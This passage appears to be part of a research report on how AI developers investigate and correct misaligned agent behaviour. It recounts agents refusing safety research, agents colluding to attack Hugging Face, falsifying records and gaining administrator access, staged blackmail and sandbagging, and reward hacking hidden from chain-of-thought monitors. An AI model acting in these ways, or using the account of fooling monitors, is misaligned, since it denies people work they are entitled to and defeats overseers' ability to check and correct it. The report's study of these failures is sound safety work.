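The fullest outside investigation so far concerns the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research conducted the outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days.

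In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack. Many had cybersecurity tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted to fool the program that scored them. The attack seemed mainly to be a search for information about how that program worked.

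This case is clearer on the knowledge test than the Mythos 5 case, because agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One OpenAI researcher partly explained this by saying that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. The investigators could not pursue this under the agreed scope, which also excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

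The evidence also had gaps. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, and added a broader set after the investigators raised questions about completeness. Selecting transcripts this way makes intrusion look like the agents' main activity. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but METR's catalogue had included no agent that took effective steps to erase evidence, and these agents had begun to tamper with their records.

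Most of the transcripts were too long to read, often millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

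Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, a pressure that more time would not remove. They admit this affected some of their choices in drafting the report, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could redact confidential information and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

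### Refusals

An agent can also raise suspicion by refusing to work. In a case study published in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute placed Claude models in simulated jobs as coding assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research at all. They cited concerns about the research's direction and scope, and about taking part in their own training.

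An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher knows the work hasn't been done. Investigators still need to test the model's stated reasons. A model that is overcautious about anything resembling harmful material should also refuse similar tasks that have nothing to do with AI, whereas a model that objects to research on itself should help with those.

Refusals in real use can go unnoticed. In a case from Anthropic's August disclosures, according to a report carried by Webull, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and a manual review found this only three days later. The agents may have announced the refusal in messages that no one read, which would be a failure of supervision, or they may have left it out of their reports, which might be misalignment.

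### Ten alarms with innocent explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten benign explanations in support of the broad claim that closer investigation of alarming behaviour has largely turned up innocent causes. Four of its cases, all discussed earlier, give an idea of how firm those explanations are.

| What the model did | Benign explanation | Where it happened | What remains open |
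|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 withheld damaging articles about Anthropic | It took them for an attack on itself | Staged test | Whether it would also have withheld articles about another company |
| DeepSeek R1 scored low on purpose | It misread a warning as an instruction | Staged test | Why about 6% of runs still scored low after a thorough rewrite |
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone | One sentence in the prompt encouraged it | Staged test | Why 18% of runs still did so without that sentence |
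| Claude Mythos Preview used methods its users would not endorse | It was overzealous about finishing its task | Testing and internal use | Whether overzealousness is an innocent explanation at all |

The first three explanations are at least partly right, but they come from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. Artificial scenarios are more likely than ordinary work to contain a confusing instruction or a sentence that invites a dramatic response, so innocent explanations should be easier to find in them. Such explanations may not be as common among alerts from a company's own coding agents.

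The fourth case again raises the disagreement over whether recklessness counts as misalignment. METR classes all 13 Mythos Preview incidents in its catalogue as deliberate action against the user's intention. Reviewers would disagree in the same way about OpenAI's long-running model.

Closer investigation can also make a case look worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the first explanation was innocent, but the reruns contradicted it. The list excludes such cases by design. METR's catalogue has the opposite bias because it includes only incidents that already look deliberate. Neither collection can be used to estimate how often an alert will turn out to be innocent.

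The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Those are the right cases to start with, but studying only them would again leave the share of innocent alerts unknown. A company could estimate that share by also drawing 100 alerts at random and investigating each as thoroughly as Anthropic investigated Mythos 5. The estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, provided the investigators' verdicts were right.

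## What happens in training after the verdict

After a reviewer reaches a verdict, the developer has to decide what to change. The table lists six kinds of change a developer could make after an agent deleted its monitor, and the verdict each one suits.

| Change | Verdict it suits | What the developer would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Benign novelty, or a mistake about what the user wanted | State that the module must stay even if it is slow | A model that already knew may ignore them |
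| Repaired training environment | A mistake or misalignment that training rewarded | Stop rewarding programs that run faster because their monitoring code is gone | The existing model keeps what it has learned |
| Training data removed or added | A mistake from a missing skill, or misalignment | Remove examples of agents stripping out oversight, and add examples that explain why it matters | Behaviour may change only in similar situations |
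| New evaluation | Any confirmed mistake or misalignment | Test whether the agent removes other modules that report on it | The test tells developers less once they train on it |
| Penalty on the behaviour | Misalignment, if the check can see the act itself | Subtract reward whenever monitoring code disappears without permission | The model may learn to hide the act |
| Withdrawal | Misalignment that is severe or poorly understood | Stop using the model and lock away its weights | The next model may have the same flaw |

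A false alarm calls for a change to the monitor and none to the model.

Repairing the training environment depends least on getting the verdict right. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for completing tasks successfully. If some tasks rewarded deleting slow monitoring code, the model could have learned to do it either thoughtlessly or deliberately, and the developer should fix those tasks in both cases. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their agents' unauthorised actions.

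### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose the agent removed its monitor on purpose and the reviewer calls it a mistake. The developer adds an instruction and a filter for destructive commands. The agent then finds a less obvious way to avoid oversight, the alerts stop, and the developer thinks it has solved the problem. Any training task that taught the behaviour also teaches it to the next model. Failing to act on early evidence can also do harm in practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

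If the agent deleted monitoring code only to make a program faster, but the reviewer calls it misalignment, the company loses a useful agent or pays for much closer supervision. It may also penalise every deletion of monitoring code, so the agent learns to leave obsolete monitors in place even when a user asks it to remove them. If the agent's fault was that it didn't check what code was for before removing it, that fault remains, and the agent might later delete a backup for the same reason.

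A company can compare these costs to decide when to act. If p is the probability of misalignment, treating the agent as misaligned is worthwhile when

p > cost of wrongly accusing / (cost of wrongly accusing + cost of wrongly clearing)

If wrongly clearing the agent is ten times as bad as wrongly accusing it, the threshold for taking precautions is a 1/11 probability of guilt, or about 9%. The three findings in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule raised that probability to 36%, so they would justify precautions even though the agent was still more likely to be innocent.

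A pause requires less evidence than retraining because it disrupts little and is easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a low threshold for pausing after the most severe alerts. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

Companies have also stopped larger projects before they had a full explanation. On July 25, 2026, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests. The newsletter thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's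 chief executive, cited "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models.

### How OpenAI corrected its long-running model

The clearest published account of an incident and its correction concerns the OpenAI model that posted its contest results publicly. OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's internal use, so it could pause access while it worked on the problem.

OpenAI first turned the observed failures into new evaluations designed to provoke similar behaviour. The existing tests had missed these failures, partly because they were built for shorter tasks. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on the new evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures. It changed several other things at about the same time, so the evaluations may account for only part of any improvement.

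In one of those changes, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and it then stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that some of the misbehaviour had been mistakes, in which the model broke instructions because it had forgotten them. Forgetting wouldn't explain the case in which the model openly worked around a security scanner, so better memory wouldn't prevent it.

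OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user is then making a quick version of the reviewer's decision, but wants the task finished and may be too ready to call the alert a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands had stalled and it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The low rating is reasonable if severity means the harm done, but less so if it means what the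 model tried to do.

The replays did not always reproduce the original act, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not rebuild the environments perfectly. If an act recurs in 4% of replays, investigators need 74 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A set of replays can therefore show no problem without ever testing the safeguard against the act it was meant to prevent. Restarting just before the act makes it more likely to recur. In the illustration, the deletion rate rose to 84% after step 27.

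Developers can also run a new monitor on the original transcripts, which are known to contain the act. OpenAI tested an AI reviewer that checks risky commands before they run on transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Both results benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack to look for.

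OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It didn't say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders can't work out how low the rate might be.

Anthropic also built a test from its cybersecurity incidents, after its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment that severe. The test includes a misconfigured security exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. It should show whether a later model makes the same choice as in those incidents, although the next serious incident may look quite different.

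### Clearer instructions can help even when the model knew

OpenAI based another evaluation on the Hugging Face attack, measuring how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's research tests had used much lighter instructions.

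The effect is surprisingly large, given that many of the agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Clearer instructions are therefore worth trying even after a finding of misalignment. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. As in the shutdown experiments, a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have the motive that led it to misbehave without one.

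### Tracing a behaviour to data and rewards

To fix the training, developers have to find which part of it caused the behaviour. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining for every set of suspected examples is usually far too expensive, so investigators estimate the effect of removing them instead.

In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The effect of one attempt on the probability P of some later behaviour is roughly

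change in log P ≈ η × A × (g₁ · g₂)

Here η is the size of the training step, and A is how much more reward the attempt earned than the average attempt at that task. The vector g₁ is the direction of parameter change that makes the attempt more likely, and g₂ is the direction that makes the later behaviour more likely. If the two directions are similar, rewarding the attempt also makes the later behaviour more likely.

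Suppose each of 100 rewarded attempts adds 0.02 to log P. Each attempt would raise the probability by only about 2% of its current value, so no single one would stand out as the cause. Together they would multiply the probability by about 7.4, so a habit that appeared in 0.5% of runs would appear in about 3.7%. The estimate becomes less reliable over long training, because both directions change as the model does.

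In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), investigators traced a harmless habit with simpler comparisons. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The investigators later noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

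They then compared training outputs for the same task with and without mentions of these creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Creature mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the personality was retired, but that also removed the instructions that had encouraged playful language, so the drop doesn't show the effect of the reward alone. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to rely on an instruction in its coding product for that model. The post gives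 no rate for a model trained from the start without the faulty reward, which would have been the best test of the repair.

An investigator could study the deleted monitor the same way, by comparing training attempts that removed a reporting module with attempts at the same task that kept it. If one reward consistently favoured removal, the developer would know which reward to fix.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs and found that training had rewarded more serious misbehavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a flaw that gave it access, copied the answer exactly and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator access to the machine and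 changed the time, and training rewarded this too. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the model's training runs.

The second task was impossible by the intended route, and impossible tasks were also important in the attack itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the cybersecurity test, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. This may be only because unsolved tasks kept agents working longer, which made them more likely to join the message board, but removing or repairing such tasks would help in either case.

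### When the cause is something missing

A search for the training examples that caused a behaviour can fail because there may not be any. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in staged tests. It considered three explanations: training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, or the safety training had a gap. It attributed the blackmail mainly to the gap. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself.

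Researchers suggest that, in a situation its safety training hadn't covered, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on invented documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

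The case against the other two explanations is weaker. The evidence offered is that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that test used environments that target harmlessness. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training on coding or other skills had contributed to the blackmail.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs in one earlier comparison, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on this family of tests. Anthropic changed a great deal between the two models, so the drop can't be attributed to any one fix.

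### How a penalty can teach concealment

Subtracting reward whenever a monitor flags an episode risks reinforcing anything that avoids a flag, including better concealment. This risk exists even if the monitor reliably caught the behaviour before the penalty was introduced.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The commentary *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that the company had already seen conflicting training pressures distort o3's reasoning.

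A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose cheating earns 1 point, getting caught deducts 2, and an honest attempt at an impossible task earns nothing. A monitor that reads the chain of thought catches 90% of the cheating the model writes about and 20% of the cheating it doesn't.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 |
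| Works honestly on an impossible task | 0 |
| Works honestly on a task it can solve | 1 |

Training favours concealed cheating on the impossible task and honest work on the solvable one, so repairing impossible tasks removes much of the pressure to cheat and to conceal the cheating.

The other remedy is a check that can detect cheating even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. If the monitor caught 90% of cheating either way, concealed cheating would also average −0.8 and the model would gain nothing by hiding it. This fits a result summarised by Anthropic, in which monitoring both reasoning and outputs prevented hidden reasoning. The check only works if the act leaves evidence, such as a deleted module. Because a motive leaves no such evidence, penalising the model for writing that it wants to avoid oversight would mainly teach it not to write that.

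The Hugging Face models offer evidence from outside a designed experiment. They had learned to deceive the automated graders that decided their reward, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. When they tampered with their records to fool the graders, they were highly explicit about it in their reasoning, so investigators could still see what they were doing. A developer that started to penalise the reasoning as well could lose that evidence.

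OpenAI now plans to use more reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour during training, and to monitor reasoning across training runs. The two plans are compatible as long as the reward models score only the agent's actions, because penalising what it writes in its reasoning would make the monitoring less effective.

Another approach avoids the penalty. Anthropic also summarises work in which researchers trained a model on examples of reward hacking, but changed the prompts to ask for the hack. The model did not hack after this training. It had probably learned to follow a request, whereas the original prompts would have taught it to cheat against the user's wishes. This approach could be useful when a developer knows that an environment is flawed but can't repair it.

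### Keeping some tests out of training

Once developers train a model against a detection method, that method no longer gives independent evidence that the training worked. Suppose one monitor flags 20% of runs before training and 1% afterwards. If developers used that monitor to set the penalties, the model may have improved or may only have learned to avoid being flagged. A second monitor that was not used in training can help distinguish the two. Suppose it also flagged 20% of runs before training. If it now flags 1%, the improvement is probably real. If it still flags 18%, the model has mostly learned to avoid being flagged by the first monitor.

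The second monitor also becomes less reliable if developers keep retraining until a model passes it, even if they never use it to set a reward. If each flawed version has a 20% chance of passing by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. Keeping a test separate from training therefore means limiting how often anyone uses it to choose between models.

A company that keeps its best detector out of training may leave misbehaviour in a model that training could have removed. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick that gets past a model's safeguards. They object to it when the test stands for a much broader failure, because the training then removes the warning sign without fixing the problem. Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail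 test.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, since later models may be trained on descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose main training came before Anthropic described the blackmail scenarios.

Tools that read a model's internal activity are good candidates for keeping out of training. Lindsey wants these tools partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. If developers penalised a model whenever such a tool indicated a bad motive, they might train the model to have internal activity that the tool misreads, and they would have few other ways to notice.

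### How far a correction carries

Kutasov and colleagues tested what happens when developers train an AI on cases like the one that went wrong. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI could have achieved its goal unethically but didn't. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour in three similar tests only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then produced new responses in which the model was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. They did this by adding instructions, such as a description of the model as deeply opposed to deception, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The actions in the two sets of examples were equally good, so the explanations seem to have made the difference.

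But training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

In the most successful data, which looked quite different from the test, a user described an ethical dilemma of their own and the model gave careful advice in line with its constitution. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

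The researchers had turned off the model's separate chain of thought, so the reasons in this training were explanations written for the user. The method therefore doesn't directly reward or penalise private reasoning, which should make it less likely to encourage concealment.

Other experiments disagree about how far the effects of such training generalize. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. In settings close to those in the documents about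 misaligned AI, the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The two papers used different documents and models, so the disagreement may come from the content of the documents or from the training that followed.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of development, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

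Public benchmarks already measured these failures, but a flagged episode may reveal one that nobody has measured before. Anthropic adds that the study didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains did last, but they showed this only for training aimed at harmlessness. They don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking if the environments still encouraged it.

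In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from the best of many datasets, tested on a few staged scenarios. Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company during a security exercise, which supports Lindsey's more cautious view.

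After correcting the agent that deleted its monitor, a developer would therefore learn little from seeing it leave that monitor alone. A better test would use forms of oversight that the corrective training didn't include, such as a slow audit log or a human approval step that delays the agent's work, and check whether the agent leaves those in place too.
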